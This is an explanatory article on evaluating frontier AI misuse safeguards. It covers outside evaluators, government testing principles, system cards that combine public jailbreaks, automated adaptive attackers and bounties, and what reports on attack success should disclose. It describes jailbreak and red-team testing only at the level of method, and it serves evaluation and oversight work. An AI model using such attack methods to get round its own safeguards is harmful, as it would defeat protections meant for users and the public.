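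Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to want a good result. They may also get access that ordinary users don't have, such as accounts that the company agrees not to ban. But they depend on the developer for that access and for enough time to use it. UK AISI, for example, had only a short time to test Fable 5.

Government evaluators have also tried to standardise this testing. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* aims to connect such evaluations with decisions by presenting an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

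Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 combined old public jailbreaks, an automated adaptive attacker, outside experts and results from a bounty. This is better than relying on any one of them, because the clean result on public jailbreaks would have been misleading by itself. For a safeguard against severe harm, a developer should give the most weight to the strongest attack anyone found, even if every other test came out clean.

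### What a report should disclose

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that reports define success, identify the grader and its threshold, and explain how testers chose among several answers. Reports should also give the number of attempts, the rules for stopping and the attacker's access to the model. Two attacks with the same number of answers can require very different amounts of computation, since one may use another model to write thousands of prompts. A graph of success rate against the number of attempts would be more informative than one percentage.

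Published system cards only partly meet this standard. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't report blocked prompts and blocked pictures separately. Readers of Anthropic's reports on its classifiers have to trust its undisclosed test questions and automatic grading.

Developers can reasonably withhold some test details, because publishing a working jailbreak or a detailed question about weapons could help an attacker. They can still publish the testers' budget and level of access, the false-alarm rate, and how often the grader agreed with people. An outside evaluator can inspect the withheld questions and answers and report whether they support the developer's claims.

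A report should also give the version tested and the date of the test. In 2024, the AI Security Institute said that outside developments, including new ways of circumventing safeguards, can change what users get from a model. Developers therefore need to repeat the test when someone finds a new kind of attack, even if they haven't changed the model or the filter.
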